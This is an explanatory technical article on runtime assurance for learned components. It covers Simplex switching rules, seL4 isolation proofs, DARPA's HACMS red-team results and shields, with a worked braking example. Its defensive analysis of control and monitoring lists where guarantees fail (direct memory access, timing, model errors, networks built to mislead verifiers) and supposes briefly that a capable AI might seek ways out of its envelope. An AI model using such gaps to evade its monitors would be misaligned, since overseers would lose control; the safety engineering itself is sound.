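# Verifying the software around a learned component versus verifying its behaviour

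## The envelope, the learned component, and what can be proved of each

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers who put one into an aircraft, car or robot surround it with conventional software, called the envelope. The envelope consists of an operating-system kernel that runs the programs, a monitor that watches the system, a switch that can take control away from the network, and a simpler fallback controller that then takes over. Engineers can try to prove that the envelope keeps the whole system safe or that the network itself behaves well, and "verified" can mean either.

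The demand for proof comes from industry standards. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), and no test programme flies that long. Civil certification also expects engineers to specify and verify a component's correct behaviour completely before it operates. Collins Aerospace, an aerospace manufacturer that has worked on autonomous aircraft for the US defence research agency DARPA, calls this a serious barrier because nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a network that reads camera images. Testing many inputs does not solve the problem, because the possible inputs are effectively infinite and a network that does well on a large sample can still fail on the next one.

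### A vehicle, an obstacle and a brake

In one example, a vehicle drives straight toward an obstacle. A camera feeds a neural network, which sets the vehicle's speed. A radar measures the distance to the obstacle, and a short, ordinary program can apply the brakes fully.

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant, which here is the vehicle with its motor, brakes and tyres. A controller is whatever sets the plant's inputs. The network is the main controller and the braking software is the fallback. The state is the set of numbers that describes the plant at one moment. For this vehicle, distance to the obstacle and speed are enough.

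A safety specification defines precisely which states or outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. For an automatic emergency braking system much like this one, *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) uses the specification that the distance is always greater than zero. The states that a specification permits form the safe set, so the safe set here contains every combination of speed and distance in which the vehicle has not hit anything.

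That includes some hopeless combinations. Hobbs and colleagues give the case of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, so it is in the safe set, and no brake will stop it in time. The states from which the fallback can still keep the vehicle in the safe set from then on form a smaller set, the recoverable set, and an envelope has to act before the vehicle leaves it. (Hobbs and colleagues use other names: their "constraint set" is the safe set here, and their "safe set" is the recoverable set.)

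To work out where the recoverable set ends, engineers need a world model, the mathematical description of the environment against which they prove a safety claim. For the braking vehicle, this can be just two equations. Distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and under full braking the speed falls at a fixed rate. These are enough to compute when the brake must come on, but they are idealised, since tyres grip less on wet leaves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system departs from it significantly.

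### Two claims

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, has a stated property for every input the model allows. Applied to the vehicle, it can aim at either of these:

- The envelope claim: whatever the network outputs, the system stays in the safe set.
- The network claim: for every input in a given region, the network's outputs have property P.

The envelope claim is that, for every possible network and every starting state x(0) in the recoverable set R, the state x(t) lies in the safe set S at all later times t. The claim therefore does not depend on which network is used.

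Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that a single bound on the probability of a safety violation holds for any generator. A generator is anything that proposes actions to the gate, the part of the envelope that admits or refuses each proposal. The bound holds even for a generator that has access to the plant's true state, all the sensor noise so far and the gate's own list of admissible actions, and then picks the worst option it can find. It also stays the same if someone swaps the generator during a run. With a poor generator, however, the gate refuses more often, so the fallback runs more often and the vehicle gets less done.

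*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard form of a claim about the network: for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) is in a set Y of acceptable outputs. A common instance is local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from one known image by at most a small amount ε, and Y contains the outputs that rank the known image's label highest. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) cites another instance, the input-output properties of ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned and other aircraft.

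X has to be a set that a verification program can handle, typically one that linear inequalities on the input numbers can describe. An engineer would like to prove that the network commands a low speed for every image that shows an obstacle within thirty metres, but nobody can write "images that show an obstacle" as inequalities on pixels. X is therefore limited to small neighbourhoods around known images.

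A program that verifies claims about a network must be sound, meaning that it reports that a property holds only if it does. A complete verifier also always reaches an answer and never rejects a true property. Many practical verifiers are sound but not complete, because they save time by computing a larger set of outputs that contains the true one. If this larger set fits inside Y, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier cannot confirm the property, though it may well be true.

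The claims also differ in scope. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while people usually care about the relation between inputs and outcomes. The network claim covers only the network's output, a number for the speed. The envelope claim extends to whether the vehicle hits the obstacle, which is why it needs the two equations.

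### What each claim rests on

*The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020), an introduction to a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, defines the trusted computing base as the part of a system that must operate correctly for the whole to be secure. A safety proof also has a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. Engineers have good reason to list all of it, because a proof's assumptions are "where fault can still occur" (seL4 Foundation, *What the Proofs Assume*).

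The list for the envelope claim contains the radar, the braking software, the switch, the kernel, the processor, the physical brakes and the world model. The vehicle must also start in the recoverable set, and the network must have no other route to the motor. The network is not on the list, which is most of the claim's appeal.

A design can easily make safety depend on the learned component by accident. In the emergency-braking system that *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) uses as its example, a neural network detects obstacles in the camera image, and the brake controller acts on what it detects. If the network misses an obstacle, the vehicle may not brake, and a proof about the controller alone will not help. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* analyses such a design twice, once with an optimistic stand-in for the network and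 once with a pessimistic one that misclassifies every picture. Where the vehicle avoids a collision even with the pessimistic stand-in, the network's errors do not matter. Where it is safe only with the optimistic one, they may matter a great deal, and the method searches those conditions for misclassifications that lead to a crash. The search cannot prove that there are no failures, but the analysis does identify the conditions under which safety depends on the network.

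The claim about the network depends on different assumptions. The verifier must be sound, real inputs must fall inside X, and the property P must be relevant to safety. The deployed network must also compute the same function as the one in the proof, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit the order and precision of arithmetic on the deployed machine, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested.

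### Each claim without the other

If the network is so poorly trained that it commands full speed at every image, the vehicle accelerates toward the obstacle. The braking software detects from the radar that the vehicle is near the edge of the recoverable set and stops it before it hits the obstacle. The network claim is false for any sensible P, but the envelope claim is true, even though the vehicle drives too badly to be useful. Collins Aerospace and its partners demonstrated a similar case in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, on a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing. They gave a learned component a simulated defect, and the run-time monitor intervened and kept the system safe. This shows the mechanism working for one defect but doesn't prove that it would work for others.

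Suppose a network has been proved to command a safe speed for every image in X, but it runs on a kernel that lets any program write into any other program's memory. A faulty map-display program overwrites the network's speed command with a large number, the same fault wipes out the brake command, and the vehicle crashes. The claim proved about the network is still true, because the network did output a safe speed. The fault lies in the kernel, which should provide what Heiser calls isolation, running programs in sandboxes where other programs cannot interfere with them.

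The kernel is only one place where a claim about the network can be true without making the system safe. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that even formally verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the surrounding system. They also report that complete verification of realistic learned pipelines remains infeasible, and they recommend verified envelopes as a practical complement. Hobbs and colleagues, who favour envelopes, caution that an envelope is meant to raise confidence and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

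Some designs use both claims. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) divides a network's input space before deployment into a region where a verifier has certified the network's actions and a region where it has not. In the certified region, the robot executes the network's action unchecked. Elsewhere, a runtime shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shield seldom intervenes, which helps performance. However, the trusted computing base is larger, because nothing in the certified region would catch an unsafe action if the proof were wrong.

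### Four strengths of the defence pattern

Defence assurance work has mostly tried to prove the envelope claim, though the Collins team also worked on methods for verifying learned components themselves. The usual design puts an unverified controller behind a small verified gate and keeps a verified fallback in reserve.

1. Nothing can bypass the gate. Every command to the motor passes through it. If the generator can reach the motor directly even some of the time, Wan and colleagues show, the probability of a bad action depends on the generator again. A rule that waives the check whenever the network reports high confidence is a bypass too.

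2. The guarantee does not depend on the generator. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety proof. This takes more care than it seems to. Suppose a gate judges each proposal by a statistical test that wrongly admits a bad one 5% of the time. If the generator has only bad proposals and keeps trying until one passes, then with independent errors the chance that a bad action gets through is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Wan and colleagues prove that the gate must instead certify a whole set of actions as free of bad ones.

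3. A trusted fallback exists. Zheng and colleagues list emergency braking, a safe hover and restricted-speed operation as examples. Such a controller gives up capability on purpose, so that engineers can analyse it completely.

4. The model of the world is simple. Two equations describe the braking vehicle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate world models by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers, and that this may not be possible for an AI system that deals directly with human users or the world economy.

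Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for systems of the second sort too. Their programme, guaranteed-safe AI, includes designs with a gatekeeper, which lets an AI's action take effect only after a safety check against a world model. In principle, this is the defence pattern with a far more capable generator and a far larger world. Does a gatekeeper keep the four strengths under those conditions, or does it only move the unverified part from the AI to something else that everyone must trust?

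## Reference monitors and verified kernels

An envelope is useless if the program inside it can get around it. Computer security researchers worked out how to prevent this long before anyone put a neural network in an aircraft. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the rules for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The computers of the time could not stop a determined user with an account from reading secret information. The usual solution was to clear everyone on a machine for the most secret information it held, which was expensive.

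Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who has a legitimate account, can write and run any program, and wants to take control of the operating system. Restricting access to the machine does not stop this user, who already has access. The defence has to be in the software that runs the user's programs, and it has to hold whatever those programs do. Similarly, an envelope around a neural network has to hold whatever the network does.

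### Three conditions

The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is effectively a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. An entry might permit a program to read a file but not to write to it. Anderson required any such mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

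In the braking vehicle, the monitor compares the distance to the obstacle with a stored threshold. If the monitor is open to tampering, a program that can write to its memory can set the threshold to zero. The monitor will still check every speed command, but it will approve all of them until the vehicle crashes.

A security mechanism that runs only some of the time can be bypassed through code that runs without it. Anderson's example is the HIS 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check off. A user who tricked the operating system into fetching the wrong data could therefore reach memory that the hardware denied to the user's own program. Anderson allowed for programs that skip the check, but counted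 them as part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

A security mechanism has to be small enough for people to check that it is tamper-proof and always invoked. GCOS III was far too big for that. With its supporting software, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

Anderson did not think that attacking a system could show it was secure either. "Tiger teams" of friendly attackers were already breaking into military and commercial systems, and no known team had yet failed. A team that succeeds has found some flaws but may have missed others. If a team did fail, Anderson argued, the system's security would still be unknown. The panel wanted a proof that a model of the mechanism is secure, followed by a demonstration that the real software corresponds to the model.

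From the beginning, the reference monitor concept left out some things that security still depends on. Someone has to identify users correctly, guard the equipment and protect the communication lines, and the hardware has to work. Anderson also worried about compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, because a compiler could insert a "trap door" that appears nowhere in the source code.

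### What the seL4 proof establishes

A kernel has full control of the processor, so a bug in it can defeat every protection that depends on it. A microkernel contains only the functions that need this control and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel divides up memory, passes messages between programs and keeps track of which program may use what. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code, which makes it small enough for the kind of analysis Anderson had in mind.

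Klein (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that this code is consistent with a specification of what the kernel should do. Computer scientists call the relation refinement. The code refines the specification if everything the code can do is something the specification allows:

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

Any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification then holds for every behaviour of the code. The proof also rules out classes of common bugs. The seL4 project lists several, including memory leaks and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

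Refinement does not show that the specification is a good one. A specification could allow one program to overwrite another, and code that faithfully refined it would be faithfully insecure. The seL4 team therefore also proved that the kernel enforces isolation, in three senses:

- Integrity: a program cannot change data that it has no authority to write.
- Authority confinement: a program cannot acquire more authority than the system's configuration permits.
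- Noninterference: nothing that happens in one partition (a group of programs with its own share of the machine) affects what programs in another partition can observe, except over channels that the designer has opened.

Integrity is the most useful of these for a vehicle. It would have stopped the faulty map-display program of the previous section from overwriting the speed command. The noninterference theorem has more restrictions. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, stated that the theorem did not cover timing channels, through which one program learns about another from how long things take. The theorem also required that devices neither interrupt the kernel nor write directly to memory. It applies only to a correctly configured kernel, though it formally defines what correct configuration means.

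### What the proof assumes

In 2009 Klein's team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. For some processor types, the team no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct, because it has proved that the machine code matches the C code. This addresses Anderson's worry about trap doors in compilers. The seL4 Foundation still lists as assumptions the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of boot code, which starts the kernel. People have reviewed this code carefully, but the proof does not cover it. The proof is also weaker for virtual memory, the hardware feature that separates one program's memory from another's, because the team had to work out for itself which conditions to prove, and the proof checker could not detect a missing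 condition.

The assumption about devices is probably the easiest to violate in a vehicle. Some devices write to memory directly, without going through the processor (direct memory access, or DMA). The processor's memory protection does not check these writes, so it fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked, and a misbehaving device can overwrite the kernel itself. According to a reply on the seL4 mailing list, the kernel cannot in general prevent this, and whoever builds the system must check the assumption. The builder can leave such devices out, add hardware that restricts their memory access, or make sure that their drivers (the programs that operate them) are trustworthy. The seL4 Foundation goes further and says that those drivers must be formally verified for the proof to hold.

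An experiment described by Fisher and colleagues shows how much such assumptions matter in practice. John Regehr tested a range of C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert, a compiler that its designer, Xavier Leroy, proved correct. All the CompCert bugs were in the front end or the model of the hardware, which Leroy's proof relied on without verifying them. In the part that Leroy had verified, about six years of processor time turned up no wrongly translated code, while every other compiler in the test had such errors. The list of assumptions was therefore a reliable guide to where the remaining bugs were.

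### HACMS: rebuilding a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether proofs of this kind could protect real vehicles from hackers. It assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers know everything about a vehicle, including its source code, but have no physical access to it. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, report the results.

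The researchers worked on vehicles in pairs. They developed their tools on an open-source vehicle, and people with access to a proprietary one then applied the tools there. The aircraft pair was a commercially available quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Before rebuilding began, DARPA gave a red team of professional penetration testers six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then take control of the aircraft.

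In the first phase, the aircraft team rebuilt the quadcopter's software almost from the ground up. It installed a new operating system and rewrote much of the flight-control and communication software in Ivory, a deliberately restricted programming language that produces only memory-safe code, meaning code that cannot read or write memory it has no business with. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota supplied tools that derive properties of the whole system from guarantees about its parts. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and most of the old functions, though only about 80% of the navigation between GPS waypoints. The team proved three things about it:

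- The software is memory-safe.
- It drops every message that is malformed or not authenticated.
- If an authenticated, well-formed message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller will eventually act on it.

These claims are modest compared with those proved for seL4. They concern how the software handles memory and messages, and they would hold even for a quadcopter that flew badly. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a command to stop could arrive too late without violating the third property. An attacker who jams the radio can also prevent messages from arriving. But the properties are well chosen for defending against a remote hacker. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the source code and design documents, and could not break in.

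The second phase is more relevant to learned components, because the team put unverified software on board. Designers can rarely replace everything in a vehicle, so verified parts have to keep working next to parts an attacker may control. The team gave the quadcopter a second computer for communication and flight plans, and ran seL4 on it with two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code. The other ran Linux with a camera application and had access to the camera and WiFi drivers. Boeing arranged the Little Bird's software in a similar way.

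This time DARPA gave the red team root access to the Linux partition, so it could run any code there with full administrator rights. In six weeks it could not get out of the partition or disrupt the operation of either aircraft. In one test, an attack from inside the partition destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but every flight-critical function continued to work. The verified code also did not seem to interfere with flying, since the safety pilot on the Little Bird noticed no difference in how it handled.

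A failed attack is weak evidence on its own, and Anderson would have given it little weight. The red team had only six weeks, and a foreign intelligence service might be more skilled. But here there was also a proof, and each partly makes up for the other's limitations. A proof cannot test its own assumptions, but an attacker with administrator rights and access to hardware drivers can at least try to violate some of them, including the assumption about devices that write directly to memory. The red team's failure is decent evidence that the builders had configured the kernel properly and dealt with its listed assumptions on these two aircraft. It is weaker evidence about the next aircraft, which will have different devices.

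In the third phase, the researchers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides the rest of the software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area. They proved that the Little Bird's geofencing software was functionally correct, and seL4 protected it from tampering. In the final demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside its area despite malware introduced by a disloyal maintenance worker and malware preloaded on a camera module.

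Fisher and colleagues call the method a "cyber-retrofit", after the way engineers protect an old building from earthquakes by lifting it and rebuilding the foundations. Anderson had written that there was little chance of making a system secure by retrofit. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because HACMS put a new kernel under the old software rather than patching it, and left some of the old programs running on top, where they could do little harm. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, credits the results with a clause in the John McCain National Defense Authorization Act that directed the Department of Defense to study the programme's methods.

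### AI-written proofs in 2026

HACMS followed the rule "Don't verify all code", partly because verification needed so much expert labour. AI is now reducing that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show only that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The libraries may still have other bugs, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*,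 went beyond crashes and proved central security properties of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal, without modifying that code.

Engineers who build envelopes can therefore hope to verify the kernel along with the device drivers that seL4 has to make assumptions about, the code that reads incoming messages, the monitor and the fallback. Anderson's demand for smallness then applies mostly to the specification, which people still have to read and agree with. Specifications can be long. The 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that someone has to trust, roughly three times the length of seL4's C code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to specification and modelling.

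### Isolated programs can still give bad commands

Even if the braking vehicle's network runs in its own partition on seL4, with sound hardware and every assumption satisfied, it can misclassify an obstacle as open road and output a full-speed command. The network has permission to send speed commands, so the kernel delivers this one to the motor. The vehicle then accelerates toward the obstacle without violating any theorem about seL4.

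None of the kernel proofs covers whether a correctly isolated program issues wise commands. Anderson's table has entries such as "read" and "write", and a program that may write to the motor may write any number. The HACMS proofs have the same gap. They show that the quadcopter acts on well-formed messages from an authenticated operator, including an order to fly into a wall.

A gate needs a world model that predicts what a command would do in order to catch a bad one. The geofence is a first step. It checks where the aircraft is and overrides any software that would take it outside the permitted area, whatever the reason. But its specification covers only the boundary, so it does not prevent the aircraft from hitting a tree inside the zone. It also depends on the accuracy of the aircraft's position data. A gate needs a richer world model to prevent collisions, and proofs about the kernel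 do not provide one.

### Why the pattern carried over to neural networks

HACMS had no neural network. Its unverified parts were Linux, a camera application and whatever code the red team chose to run. Engineers nevertheless reused the pattern for systems with neural networks.

The isolation proof uses no facts about the code inside the partition. It holds for a camera application, for malware and for a network with badly trained weights, because the kernel handles each of them as a program with certain permissions. The envelope claim has the same form. In one respect a network should be easier to contain than the red team, because the red team was trying to get out, but this advantage would disappear with an AI system capable enough to look for ways out. The seL4 project now recommends its kernel for running critical applications alongside "untrusted workloads", which include neural networks.

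There was also a practical reason, which was that HACMS showed engineers could prove something valuable about a whole vehicle while leaving much of its software unverified. Verifying Linux would have taken too much work, and being able to leave a component unverified is even more useful when it is a network that nobody knows how to specify completely. Some of the same companies were also involved. Rockwell Collins, which built tools for HACMS, later became part of Collins Aerospace, whose monitor for a taxiing Boeing aircraft the previous section described. ARIA, a British government research agency, has since cited HACMS as a precedent for guaranteed-safe AI, whose gatekeepers would also have to meet Anderson's three conditions.

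The comparison with the HACMS quadcopter is limited because a learned component often does the steering. The quadcopter could keep flying without its camera application because verified flight software was in control all along. If a network is flying the aircraft and the envelope blocks its commands, something else has to take over, even if the isolation is perfect. The envelope therefore needs a fallback and a rule for when to switch to it.

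## Switching from a learned controller to a verified fallback

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it runs and overriding its main controller when safety would otherwise be lost. A common design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s and was not originally developed for neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories and defence systems to be able to upgrade their control software without shutting down. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, they describe a plant that never adopted a better production process, partly because the last change to its control code had halted the whole line.

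Engineers usually protected against computer failure by running copies of one program on several computers and following the majority. This does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues kept a reliable old controller alongside the new one and judged the new one by its effect on the physical system. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could put any bug into the control software while it ran, and control of the pendulum never became worse than it was under the old controller.

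### The three parts and the switching rule

A Simplex system consists of an unverified controller (here a neural network), a fallback and a decision module. In each control period, a short fixed interval, the software reads the sensors and sets the plant's inputs. The neural network proposes an action, and the decision module either passes it on or gives control to the fallback.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program stops it from adding, changing or deleting items and then checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, however the fast program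 works.

Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the command would leave the plant in a state that the fallback can handle. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

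The states that the fallback can handle are the recoverable set, R. For the proof, R needs two properties:

1. Every state in R is also in the safe set.
2. If the fallback runs for one control period from any state in R, the system stays in R throughout.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define R as the largest such set. A smaller set with both properties is just as safe, but the fallback takes over sooner. Write Reach(x, u) for all the states that the system might pass through in one control period if it starts at state x and carries out action u. The decision module then follows one rule:

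admit action u at state x only if Reach(x, u) ⊆ R

The rule tests against R because the safe set also contains states from which a crash is unavoidable.

### The safety proof and its assumptions

The proof is by induction on the control periods. The system starts in R. Suppose it is in R at the beginning of some period. The decision module admits the network's action only if every state the system can reach during the period is in R, so the system stays in R if the action is admitted. If the module rejects the action, the fallback runs, and the system stays in R by the second property. In both cases the system is in R when the next period begins. The system therefore never leaves R, which lies inside the safe set, so it always stays in the safe set.

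No step depends on how the network chose its action, so the result holds for any network. But the proof does depend on several other things:

- **The dynamics model.** In the case where the module admits the action, Reach(x, u) has to contain everything the real system might do. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes every behaviour the real system can show and possibly more. The boundary of R also comes from a model, so an error there affects the other case too.
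- **The state estimate.** The module applies the rule to the state that the sensors report. If the readings are uncertain, it has to apply the rule to every state that fits them. When the module's own calculation involves no randomness, Wan and colleagues show, all the statistical risk lies in this estimate.
- **Timing.** The module has to decide within the period, and the fallback has to start at once. A faulty controller can prevent this by using up the processor's time, so Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety software higher priority.
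- **The fallback.** The case where the module refuses relies entirely on the second property of R. Somebody has to prove it, and the fallback's hardware has to work.
- **Isolation.** The network must have no way to corrupt the other two parts or to reach the motor around them. A kernel such as seL4 can enforce this.

### The braking vehicle in numbers

Suppose the vehicle from the first section drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it at 5 m/s², the control period is 0.1 s, and the network can make it accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². A vehicle at speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres to stop, so R contains the states in which the gap to the obstacle is larger than v²/10. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 40 m.

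If the module waited until the gap was 40 m, it would be too late, because the network can do harm for one more period before the next check. In the worst case it accelerates as hard as it can:

- The vehicle travels 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 2.015 m during the period.
- Its speed rises to 20 + 3 × 0.1 = 20.3 m/s.
- From that speed it needs 20.3²/10 = 41.2 m to stop.

The module must therefore reject full acceleration when the gap is about 43.2 m or less. If it accepts the command at 43.3 m, then one period later the gap is 41.285 m and the speed is 20.3 m/s. The module rejects the next command, and the vehicle travels 41.209 m while braking and stops less than 8 cm from the obstacle. A command to hold the speed at 20 m/s needs a gap of only 42 m, provided the motor executes it.

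Now suppose that the radar can be wrong by 2 m in either direction. The true gap may be 2 m shorter than the reading, so the module has to switch at a reading of 45.2 m. If the radar in fact reads 2 m short, the vehicle brakes at a true gap of 47.2 m, which is 4 m sooner than it had to. The same arithmetic gives the cost of weakening other assumptions, one at a time:

| Assumption | Gap at which the module must switch |
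|---|---|
| As above, with perfect sensors | 43.2 m |
| Radar error of up to 2 m | 45.2 m |
| Control period of 0.2 s | 46.5 m |
| Speedometer up to 1 m/s too low | 47.5 m |
| Brakes that achieve only 4 m/s² | 53.5 m |

The assumption about braking matters most here. If the engineers assume a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², a vehicle that starts to brake 43.2 m from an obstacle hits it at about 7 m/s. The proof is still valid, but its braking assumption is false on that road.

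Assumptions about sensors can be less obvious than one about a radar's error. Phan and colleagues apply nearly the same rule to a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors around its edge. An obstacle might stick out between two sensors' lines of sight, so they add a margin of 1 cm and assume that no obstacle sticks out further. A longer spike, thin enough to fit between the lines of sight, would invalidate the guarantee.

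### NASA's machine-checked switching rules

Researchers at NASA have checked this kind of reasoning by machine. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof, and an extension of it for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They proved a general rule for Simplex systems. To apply it, an engineer picks the test that the monitor will run and a handover condition, which does the work of R, and then proves three things:

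- At the start, the system is safe, and either the monitor's test passes or the handover condition holds.
- Whenever the unverified controller runs under monitoring from a safe state, the system remains safe, and if the monitor's test fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state in which the handover condition holds, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The engineer can prove that the whole system is safe without describing the unverified controller's program, which is useful if the program is a neural network.

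Slagel and colleagues applied the rule to three drone examples, and the proofs revealed design requirements that are easy to miss. In the first example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. The proof succeeded only after the team limited the time between the monitor's checks to the time the drone needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. In another example, the unverified controller may fly the aircraft anywhere within an inner circle. If the aircraft leaves the circle, the fallback turns at a fixed rate until the aircraft faces the centre and then flies straight back. The ring of permitted airspace around the circle must be wide enough for the overshoot between two checks plus the full width of the turn. The inner circle must also be large enough that the turn cannot go around the centre, because the aircraft would then keep circling and never face it.

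The black box in these proofs may fly the drones in any way within given speed limits, so something has to enforce those limits while the network is flying. The proofs also cover mathematical models of the drones, not the software on board. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of using runtime assurance in an industrial system.

### Returning control to the network

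In early Simplex designs, a controller that had proposed one unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. This is safe, but one bad proposal can end the mission. The opposite policy returns control as soon as the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that control may then switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out motors and is unpleasant for passengers. NASA's rule also has a version that allows switching back, which requires an additional proof that the monitor's original test passes whenever control passes back from the fallback.

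In the Neural Simplex architecture of Phan and colleagues, the decision module can use either of two methods to decide when to return control from the fallback to the neural controller. It can simulate the network and the plant for some time ahead and return control if no new switch to the fallback would occur, or it can wait until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. The choice affects how often the system switches controllers but not its safety, because the module still checks every action after the neural controller resumes.

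Neural Simplex also retrains the network, to keep it from repeating its mistake when it regains control. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. While the fallback is in control, the network continues to propose actions, but they are not carried out. A simulator works out the state each action would have led to, and the network receives a large penalty if that state is unrecoverable.

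In the rover study, the module switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs, which gave about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without any envelope from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the retraining updates came from situations the rover had got into. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the results may overstate the benefit of retraining. And 8 failures in 1,000 runs is far too many for a system that can hurt people, so the retrained network still needs the envelope.

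The researchers also simulated an artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to a diabetic patient. Its fallback can only turn the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin from the body. R therefore has to exclude states in which the insulin already delivered will push blood sugar too low. The network, which the researchers had deliberately undertrained, initially took unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs, but after 61 updates it took none.

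Neural Simplex's trusted computing base does not include the network, so the network's weights can change even during a mission.

### Shields

A shield checks each action the network proposes and replaces the unsafe ones, but otherwise leaves the network in control. Alshiekh and colleagues, whose work Phan and colleagues review, compute a shield automatically from a model of the system's dynamics and a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the door never opens while the lift is moving". Their shield can run during training or use. Filters based on barrier functions, whose sign separates safe from unsafe states, are similar, but they change an action only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

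With a shield, any permitted action can replace a blocked one, so engineers do not have to design and trust one particular fallback controller. They do have to trust the program that computes the shield and the model it uses, which must have a finite number of states and actions. A vehicle's speed and position vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into a finite number of cells without leaving any dangerous behaviour out of the model.

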